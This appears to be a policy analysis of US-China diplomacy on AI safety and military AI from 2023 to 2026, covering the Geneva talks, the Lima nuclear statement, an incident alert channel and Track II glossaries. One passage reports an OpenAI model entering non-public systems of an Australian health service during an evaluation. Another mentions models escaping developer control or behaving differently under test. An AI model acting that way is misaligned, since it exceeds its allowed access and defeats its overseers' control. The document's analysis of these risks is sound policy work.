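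The opposite reading rests on the fact that members may also align their rules and technical standards for AI, which overlaps with the work of the global dialogue and the International Telecommunication Union. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, puts harmonizing standards first among the organization's functions. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, stresses that the organization operates outside the UN system and sees it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on standards. SESEC thinks the organization can be read as an alternative to the existing rules, and leaves open whether members will shape the standards or simply adopt Chinese ones. If 38 countries bought AI systems built to a standard from Shanghai, it would be hard to replace that standard with a later UN one.

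Magliveras takes the competitive view furthest, describing newcomers trying to "usurp" a task that the UN should have performed. But he also expects that the organization's work could become a basis for UN negotiations, in which case it would have both contributed to the UN process and steered it. The two readings are partly compatible, since China could sincerely want the UN to adopt rules on AI and still prefer that a group it leads write the first draft.

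Neither reading has much evidence behind it yet, because the organization had not begun to operate when China ratified. Guterres's praise is some evidence for the supportive reading, but a secretary-general who is a guest at a signing ceremony is unlikely to call the new body a rival. How the members handle their first technical standard would be better evidence. The supportive reading would become more likely if they took the standard to the International Telecommunication Union for other countries to amend, and the competitive reading if they wrote it into contracts and aid projects first.

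In 2023 China supported discussions in the UN about an international institution for AI. It then proposed one itself at a conference in Shanghai and invited governments to sign an agreement there. China did not need the General Assembly's permission to do this, but it also did not wait for a UN negotiation. It evidently sees the UN as one of several places where it is willing to build institutions, provided that developing countries have seats and Washington does not lead the drafting. A government with that attitude has less reason to reject direct talks just because they take place outside the UN.

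China's documents since the action plan do little to change this. In September 2025 Xi announced a Global Governance Initiative, whose five principles, including sovereign equality and multilateralism, apply to international affairs generally. China presents it as a way to strengthen the UN, and Guo later called AI a "litmus test" for global governance, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). This makes AI more politically important to Beijing but adds no rule for armies. Chinese ministries also released two civilian plans in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. One covers data, computing power, open-source software and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The other covers ethics, and its drafters placed it within the framework of the Pact for the Future, according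 to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

### Do the texts leave room for talks with Washington?

Several clauses in the Initiative and the action plan are broad enough to cover talks between two governments about AI, though none forbids such talks or specifically invites them. In the Initiative, China calls on all countries to exchange more information about governing AI, communicate about policy and share best practices. In the action plan, it wants them to share information about safety risks. A Chinese official seeking authority to meet American counterparts could cite any of these clauses.

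An official who wanted to refuse would have a harder time finding a reason. The clause on exclusive groups applies to those that hold other countries back, which two militaries would not be doing by telling each other about malfunctioning drones. The sentence on the UN as the main channel is about digital governance, so it would not apply to a military exchange even if "main" meant "only".

The texts would make it awkward for China to agree on a limit with the United States and then press other countries to accept it. In the Initiative, China insists on equal rights and "equal rules" for all countries, whatever their size. Suppose Beijing and Washington agreed not to field drones that retrain themselves in combat. A promise about their own forces would fit the Initiative, including its request that major countries be prudent. But if they then pressed Türkiye or India to accept the same limit,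 they would be two large powers making rules for others, and critics would quote China's own principles against it.

The clearest Chinese text on the matter predates both the initiative and the action plan. On February 22, 2023, six days after Washington launched the Declaration, China published *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, on Xi's general program for international security. In it, China says it is ready for "bilateral and multilateral security cooperation with all countries" and lists twenty priorities. In the fifteenth, on AI, China refers to its position paper on military applications and says it wants an international mechanism with broad participation and rules based on wide agreement.

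China offered bilateral cooperation on AI security in the same document that called for a wider mechanism, and gave no sign that it saw a conflict between the two. The offer was general and appeared in a list that also included food supplies and piracy, so it does not prove that Chinese officers were prepared to discuss their weapons with the Pentagon. The text did not rule out such talks, however.

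## The Geneva talks and the Lima statement of 2024

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for their governments' first formal talks on AI, fifteen months after China published that paper. Six months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Both events go back to the leaders' summit at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, American officials seem to have wanted an agreement there to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command, or at least a formal dialogue on the subject, but they got neither. Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and left the nuclear question to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi.

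### What each side wanted from Geneva

Before the Geneva meeting, American officials told journalists that they were not looking for a joint statement or joint research, and that their "technology protection policies" were not up for negotiation, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They compared the talks with civilian efforts such as Britain's AI Safety Summit and did not mention the Political Declaration. China's Foreign Ministry said the talks would cover technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

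The two governments published separate readouts. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with the official English version of the Chinese readout, published by CGTN as *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the talks | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance, "other issues of concern" |
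| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Who should make the rules | "Global consensus", with no institution named | The UN "as the main channel"; a global framework with broad consensus |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Further contact | Open lines of communication on risk and safety | Closer coordination with the international community, "including the U.S." |
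| Common ground | None stated beyond the exchange of views | AI brings opportunities and risks; both sides will carry out what their presidents agreed |
| Military or nuclear AI | Nothing | Nothing |

China expressed its support for the UN and its readiness to work with the United States in the same sentence. Geopolitechs translated the first part as the UN "playing a leading role", but the Chinese phrase, *zhǔ qúdào*, means "main channel", which leaves room for other channels. China presented direct talks with Washington as a way to help form worldwide standards, and did not offer to write rules with the United States alone.

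The American position was closer to China's than it looks, because the United States was also using words that the UN had already adopted. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the American resolution on civilian AI that China had co-sponsored in the General Assembly two months earlier. Each government left the other's complaint out of its readout.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the poor result on mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The published delegation lists only partly support this. China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, and the American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. But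 the choice of Yang Tao as chairman fits Singer's account, because he headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, while the arms control department handles China's papers on military AI.

It is unclear whether nuclear weapons came up at the Geneva talks. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that China had rejected limits at Geneva on AI in its nuclear forces. Its source was Tarun Chhabra, the White House technology director who had co-chaired the talks, but its quotes from him describe only American policy. According to *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, a report by the Vietnamese state radio service VOV World, the talks probably did not touch on nuclear decisions.

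The Washington Times reported that the United States also wanted a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and an exchange of information about how each side tests and verifies its systems. Sharing that information would have been the most demanding kind of safety exchange. Nothing suggests that the delegations attempted it in Geneva, and neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry among the participants.

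China remained open to more AI talks afterwards, even though it suspended arms control talks with Washington that July over American arms sales to Taiwan. When Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, the two sides agreed to hold a second round on AI "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only a discussion of "next steps" on AI safety and risk. In these accounts, at least, China committed itself to more bilateral talks more clearly than the United States did.

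### The commitment in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, but did not sign a joint document. Their commitment on nuclear weapons consists of one sentence in each government's readout. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents "affirmed" that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence is the same in the official English version of the Chinese readout, except that "stressed" replaces "affirmed". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints the two readouts side by side. In the Chinese-language report by Xinhua's Han and Yang, the commitment is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, after a mention of the two countries' General Assembly resolutions.

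Other parts of the readouts differ more. In the White House version, both leaders stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China left that sentence out, which is odd because "prudent and responsible" is its own phrase, used in its 2021 paper on military AI and again in the Global AI Governance Initiative. China also omitted the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, but kept the lines on international cooperation and "AI for good". A Chinese reader would have learned that the presidents agreed on nuclear weapons, but not that they had discussed other military uses of AI.

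The Foreign Ministry may have thought the general sentence on military AI added nothing to what China had already said elsewhere. Or it may have wanted to avoid any suggestion that the two powers had begun to settle rules for military AI between themselves. The readouts don't show which explanation is right, but the sentence is a weak basis for later talks because only one side put it on record.

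### What the commitment leaves out

The Lima statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps leading up to it. Suppose a program examines ten ambiguous heat signatures a day in satellite pictures and mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile launch. It would raise a false alarm about every three years. Real attacks are much rarer, so almost any alarm it raised would be false. But a president with ten minutes to respond, who knew only that the program was right 99.99 percent of the time, might well believe the alarm. If the president then ordered a launch, the decision would still meet the statement's requirement of human control.

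American policy goes further than the Lima statement. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement doesn't include the word "informing", which covers warning systems, or "executing", which covers what happens after the order.

The statement also leaves out conventional weapons, some of which affect nuclear risk. AI can sort through sensor data to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, and Chinese military writers have warned that this could weaken China's nuclear forces, according to The Washington Times. China is more exposed than the United States because it has fewer nuclear weapons. RSIS (2024) cites an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones. The United States could use AI to locate China's launchers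 and destroy them with conventional missiles without contradicting anything Biden said in Lima.

The leaders also did not provide for verification, so either government could connect a launch system to software without the other knowing. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, written after he left office, Sullivan (2026) explains why this is harder to check than older arms control commitments. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but it is much more difficult to count algorithms or discover everything a given algorithm can do.

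### Why China accepted it from Washington

At the REAIM summit in Seoul two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a text that contained a similar principle. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he would not speak for the Chinese and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

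The wording of the texts that China has faced on this subject offers a better clue.

| Text | Forum | What humans must control | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | US-led coalition | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Did not endorse |
| Seoul text, September 2024 | Summit outside the UN | Much the same | Declined |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Bilateral | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Accepted |
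| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Abstained |

China accepted the Lima statement, the narrowest of the four texts, and withheld its support from the other three. One of those three was a UN resolution, so China's preferred forum was not enough to make the broader wording acceptable. The Lima statement was also the only bilateral text, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the setting. But the wording alone could explain the pattern. A country with a small arsenal may want AI to give it a few more minutes of warning, and China could accept the Lima sentence without giving up that use.

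The United States accepted a weaker commitment in Lima than it had made on its own, presumably because China would not agree to more.

The setting probably helped too. In Lima, the two presidents made the same commitment in almost the same words after negotiations between their advisers, so China was not joining dozens of other endorsers of an American text. Xi insisted at that meeting that the two countries treat each other as equals. The statement also did not require China to attend later meetings or publish anything about its forces.

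*Too Much Too Soon*, which appeared after the Woodside summit, offers a psychological reason for China's earlier reluctance. People tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it, and Chinese officials may have been especially wary because the Americans were offering only what they had already promised. This may explain why agreement took so long, but not why China eventually agreed, since the United States was still proposing it and still had nothing new to concede. A modest agreement may have become more attractive to Beijing because Biden was about to leave office and both governments said they wanted a smooth transition.

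### Did the statement cost anything?

The United States gave up nothing, since its policy was already stricter, and China also gave up nothing, as far as anyone outside its government knows. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. In *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the statement but pointed out that it was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow.

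Sullivan has since answered this objection. He writes that the statement was harder to reach than it may look, because nothing is easy with the Chinese government on serious security matters, and that this single sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so China distanced itself somewhat from Moscow by agreeing to it with Washington. In Sullivan's view, the statement proved that the two countries can manage risks together while they compete.

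The point about Russia is the best part of this reply, because it identifies a disadvantage that China accepted. The length of the negotiations is weaker evidence. It shows that Chinese officials were reluctant, but they could have been reluctant to make even a promise that changes nothing in their forces. Sullivan also helped negotiate the statement and has an interest in its reputation.

The Lima statement's value as a precedent depends on whether anyone builds on it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, identifies more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other areas of either subject. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, proposed extending the Lima principle to Britain, France and Russia and taking it to the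 UN, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun also wanted China and the United States to work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling risks, arguing that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Sun does not speak for the Chinese government, but the proposal treats the bilateral agreement as preparation for work at the UN.

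### No second round

The second round of talks on AI risk that the two governments had agreed on in August 2024 did not take place that year, and they held no formal talks on the subject in 2025. AI Safety in China describes the period after Geneva as a two-year freeze, which ended when Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue.

Neither government appears to have explained the delay, but there were several obstacles. The August agreement set no date, and the American election was then ten weeks away. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI. "No, obviously not," he replied. The new administration was not obliged to continue talks that had produced little.

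The dispute over technology also continued. A week after Geneva, RSIS warned that American restrictions and the state of relations could derail later talks, because the two governments could not separate AI from their other disputes. China still wanted relief from the chip controls, but Singer notes that the idea of trading such relief for Chinese safety commitments had already failed in 2024. In the fall of 2025, China imposed its own strict export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need.

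China's preference for the UN does not obviously explain the freeze. Chinese officials in Geneva had called the UN the main channel, and three months later China agreed to meet the Americans again.

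## The Washington and Shenzhen summits of 2026

Trump and Xi ended the freeze themselves at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, where they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, though they do not seem to have settled what the talks would cover. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the talks because Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official could take that as a warning, because a government that knows how a rival's models fail can use that knowledge to attack them as well as to make its own models safer.

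### The September talks in New York

The first exchange came four months later, during trade talks in New York on September 20. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which was then in its eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

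A diplomat led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024. Moving AI safety to the trade negotiators has an advantage, because Bessent and He are senior, meet regularly and report to their presidents. But it also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so a dispute over one could delay the other. Neither man is responsible for weapons, and none of the officials Xinhua named came from a defense ministry.

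At these talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent made the channel his main concern.

China accepted a channel for alerts about AI within a week, and its officials evidently did not insist that such alerts belong in a body open to every state. This suggests that China's preference for the UN does not rule out direct arrangements with Washington. However, the proposal was easy to accept because it did not yet oblige either side to report anything in particular.

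### The state visit

Xi arrived in Washington on September 23, the day after Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, a term researchers usually keep for AI that far surpasses human ability. Hours before the two men met on September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

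Xi sounded more ambitious, at least in the Chinese readout. He told Trump that their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He proposed continuing their dialogue on AI, jointly preventing its misuse and keeping it under human control. In the same readout, Trump agrees that the two countries should maintain dialogue and cooperate more on AI. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so this account of Trump's side comes from the Chinese government.

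Both governments then published lists of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on September 25, and Xinhua published China's list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the AI passage from each list.

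| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Alerts | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
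| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

The texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence. China's list records no such agreement, and Chinese officials still say "AI". The matter is small, but it shows that Washington may announce an agreement that Beijing leaves out of its own account. This happened again in November over something more important.

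The two lists commit the governments to talk and to build a channel, but they do not limit any system or mention military AI. When Bessent described what later talks might cover, he spoke of uncontrollable AI agents and of non-state groups obtaining cyber and biological weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These dangers could harm both governments. They are easier for the two to discuss than Chinese missile batteries or American drones, because each government worries about the other's weapons.

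### What counts as an incident

By mid-November, neither government had publicly said what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving an alert.

The few hints from the two sides differ. In New York, the Americans had proposed alerts about threats to national security. In a speech on November 10, Bessent spoke more loosely of "serious incidents". In early October, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) gave more detail in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited a person connected with the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The account wanted the two countries to decide first which situations count as major risks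 and what model behavior counts as a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a government failed to report one.

The definition could determine whether a government reports an incident like one OpenAI disclosed. The company said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might not have considered the event a threat to national security, so they might not have reported it under their own proposal. They probably would have had to report it under the Chinese account's approach, which names models that escape control as the main reason for notices. If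 Chinese officials had first found the intrusion on their own servers, they might have suspected an American intelligence agency.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that although Washington and Moscow had crisis contacts during the Cold War, China and the United States still lack common criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He worries that one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

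It is even less clear whether the channel covers weapons. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's SI models, which suggests he meant the large general-purpose models of companies like OpenAI. The software that picks out vehicles for a loitering munition is AI, and so SI in Trump's sense, but it may be a small program that people drafting a rule about advanced models could overlook.

### A separate line for the militaries

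After eight numbered items, China's list of September results ends with an agreement between the Chinese and US militaries. According to Xinhua, they agreed to sign a memorandum soon on preventing crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes this as an acceleration of existing work and notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the military dialogue and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

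This memorandum could matter more to armed forces than the AI channel. If a software fault sent an uncrewed boat into another navy's exercise area, the officers there would more readily believe an explanation from another officer than from a trade official. If the AI channel ends up with the economic teams that negotiated it, a report about the boat might have to pass through two ministries before reaching anyone who could order a ship to hold fire.

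A memorandum does not guarantee that either side will answer a call. The two defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The September statement also does not connect the memorandum with AI. The two governments would have to decide whether a malfunctioning autonomous system is a reason to call and which of the two lines to use.

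### The November round

In the November 10 speech, Bessent said that the second exchange, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to compare ways of keeping human judgment in control of the technology.

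This was the most substantial offer in the series of meetings, because comparing test methods is the deepest kind of safety exchange. It concerned models that companies release rather than systems that armies field, though some of the methods would carry over. For example, a team that can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test could apply that knowledge to a military planning program. China did not mention testing in its list of September results, so Bessent was describing what the United States hoped for rather than an agreed agenda.

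It is unclear whether the round took place. Neither government had announced a date by November 17, the day before the Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen. On November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met there, Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri with a caption that still described the next dialogue as due in November. No list of participants seems to be public. The governments may have held the round quietly, postponed it, or decided that conversations in Shenzhen were enough, much as they had counted part of a trade meeting as the first exchange.

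Abiri welcomed the dialogue and the incident channel as a good first step, but pointed out that incident notices come only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, which is close to Bessent's proposal. He thought an idea that has become US policy stands in the way.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on November 19, and the public knows what they said about AI from two sources. One is the official Chinese readout, which Xinhua published. The other is an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day, after returning from Shenzhen.

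In China's readout, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship but none on AI, which Chinese officials could have included if they had wanted to. Trump's remarks in the readout concern the relationship as a whole and Taiwan.

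Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents specifically about armed forces and counted it among the trip's major achievements. But according to AsiaOne, he gave three versions of it in one interview. The versions differ in strictness, and the table shows how each of them, and Xi's sentence, would apply to the loitering munition that chooses its own target while an operator can still recall it.

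| Wording | Source | Does the munition comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are always involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes | Bessent, as agreed | Doubtful, because choosing a target is a military decision and nobody approves it |
| SI is not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent, as agreed | Yes, unless one strike counts as major |
| No "major military operation" begins without a human being involved | Bessent, as agreed | Yes, if a commander ordered the operation |
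| AI "always remains under human control" | Xi, as a proposal | Probably, until jamming cuts the link to the operator |

The first version would change how armies fight, but the third would change almost nothing, because a general who orders an offensive is a human involved in launching it, even if 1,000 drones then pick their own targets. Bessent returned to "major" operations at the end, so that is probably the safest reading of what he thinks the presidents agreed to. He did not define "major", and the Chinese readout contains no definition either.

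The two accounts do not contradict each other. Xi's sentence is broader, since keeping all AI under human control includes military AI. The accounts differ over whether the presidents agreed on anything and whether they spoke specifically about armed forces.

Xi may have agreed, and Beijing may have left the agreement out. China's readout from Lima in 2024 omitted a sentence on developing military AI prudently that the White House had attributed to both leaders. Alternatively, Xi may have made a general remark about human control, Trump assented, and Bessent presented this as an agreement about military operations. The episode over the name "super intelligence" makes that plausible too. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" might refer to a written text, which would show what was agreed, but neither government seems to have published one.

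Without such a text, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, even though it covers far more. In Lima, both governments published almost the same sentence, and each can quote it to the other. If American officials complained that a Chinese drone swarm had attacked without a human decision, they could cite only their own treasury secretary's remarks on television. Chinese officials could answer that Xi had been speaking about AI in general. China would have the same difficulty holding the Pentagon to Bessent's words.

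The readout does not show that China rejects the principle. Its diplomats have asked for human control of weapons at the UN since 2021, in terms at least as strict as Bessent's third version. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, they also accepted new work on autonomous weapons in the CCW. As in Lima, Beijing may have thought the point redundant or wanted to avoid the appearance of a great-power deal. The United States also has little to change under the understanding, since Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

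All of this happened despite the two countries' rivalry over technology. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In the interview, Bessent also called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, but he said the agreement on human involvement was unrelated to competition. Chinese officials had used the 2024 Geneva talks to complain about such restrictions. Xi may have raised them in private this time, but he still proposed closer coordination on AI safety.

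### Washington's limit on dialogue

The Trump administration accepts talks with China but does not want them to lead to international governance of AI. After the state visit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence, but that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". Washington has also asked the G20, whose summit Trump hosts in Miami in mid-December, not to govern AI.

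Kratsios's position is coherent. Two governments can warn each other about dangers without giving a third party authority over what their companies build, and a government that believes it leads in AI has the most to lose from rules that slow everyone down. Trump gave the second reason in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

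Keeping dialogue separate from governance will be hard, though, because a useful alert channel needs rules. If the two governments agree that a model's escape from its developer's computers is a major risk, and that each must tell the other within 24 hours, they have set a bilateral standard. The Chinese account also suggests that there should be consequences when a government fails to report, which would move the arrangement further toward governance. Kratsios could accept a bilateral standard and still oppose a worldwide one. But other governments would probably ask for the same warnings, since an escaped model could damage their hospitals and banks too, and the simplest way to include them would be a body open to all states.

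Washington also still takes part in some UN discussions. It stayed in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons and let the new mandate pass, after working to keep the text from promising a treaty. But it rejects international authority over AI and suspects that even modest UN processes will lead to it, as its vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI showed. This limits how China can use the bilateral dialogue. If Beijing hoped to agree on principles with Washington first and then take them to the UN, American officials would probably object to the second step.

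### How Beijing describes the two tracks

Chinese officials did not present the dialogue as an alternative to the UN. At a press conference on September 28, three days after the state visit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called talks with the United States "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all". He also said that China wants the UN to have a central role in building a fairer system of global AI governance, as The Express Tribune reports. China had taken much the same position after the Geneva talks of 2024, when the United States had a different president.

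The Chinese state-media account made a similar connection in October, when it argued that AI discussions should let more countries be heard. A summary that the financial website Wallstreetcn placed above the article describes the November dialogue as putting AI governance into a broader "multilateral" framework, but the article itself mentions only broader exchanges between China and the United States. The summary is therefore poor evidence that Beijing wanted to use the dialogue to bring Washington into a UN process.

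On November 16, China criticized a US-led coalition on AI while preparing for Xi's meeting with Trump. The United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, and a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether it would affect the coming summit. Mao answered that nobody should divide AI along ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles", China News Service reported. In the same answer, Mao said that the two sides were in contact about the leaders' meeting. Xi received Trump three days later.

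These statements are good evidence that Beijing regards direct talks as compatible with its support for the UN, since Chinese officials had several chances that fall to say otherwise. But China risked little by making them, because the dialogue had not yet produced a rule that could conflict with anything in the UN. The statements also concern AI in general, and Guo did not say whether China would discuss its armed forces' systems in the same dialogue. The trade officials who opened it in New York are not responsible for those systems.

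## The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue and technical safety exchange

No official exchange of military AI testing methods between China and the United States is publicly known. American officials reportedly wanted one in 2024, and what Bessent proposed in November 2026 was to compare tests of the models that companies release. Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, wrote in June 2026 that the two countries could "perhaps even, in the future" share some testing practices, which suggests that Qi knew of no such sharing at the time. The essay appears in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

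The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. These talks are the closest thing to a technical safety exchange. Diplomats call this kind of meeting between experts and former officials a Track II dialogue.

### Who takes part

The project's first leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired general who had commanded American forces in Afghanistan, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, later headed the American team, he said at a Brookings event (2025). The teams usually meet in third countries. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026).

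The Chinese team has closer ties to the armed forces than the trade officials who opened the government dialogue in New York do. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 contributors, including two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army. One of the professors works in a department of intelligent science, so the group has some engineering knowledge as well as diplomatic experience.

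Neither team can commit its government to anything. R. David Edelman, an American member who used to work in government, sees this as an advantage. He says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that members can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability". But a government can also ignore the results.

By the spring of 2024 the two teams agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi accepted nearly the same principle in Lima that November. The dialogue may have made the principle more familiar in Beijing, but the US government had been pursuing it on its own, so the timing is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the agreement.

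### One term in two languages

The teams' most tangible product is a pair of glossaries, often called a shared glossary. Each team defines the terms in its own way so that the other can see how it understands them. The first versions came out in August 2024. At the Munich round in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms about risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

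"Loss of control" (*shīkòng*, 失控) took longer, and was on the agenda in both November 2025 and February 2026. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing and proposed one in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Under Li's definition, control is lost if either the system fails to pursue the objectives that people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since updated, includes only the second condition, defining loss of control as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system".

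Suppose an American loitering munition mistakes a school bus for an armored vehicle and dives, but its operator notices and recalls it in time. This is a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because nobody intended the munition to attack a bus, but not under the American one, because the operator was in command throughout. If the two governments agreed to notify each other of every "loss of control" without defining the term, Beijing would expect a call and Washington would see no reason to make one. Chinese officials who learned of the incident later might conclude that the Americans had hidden it.

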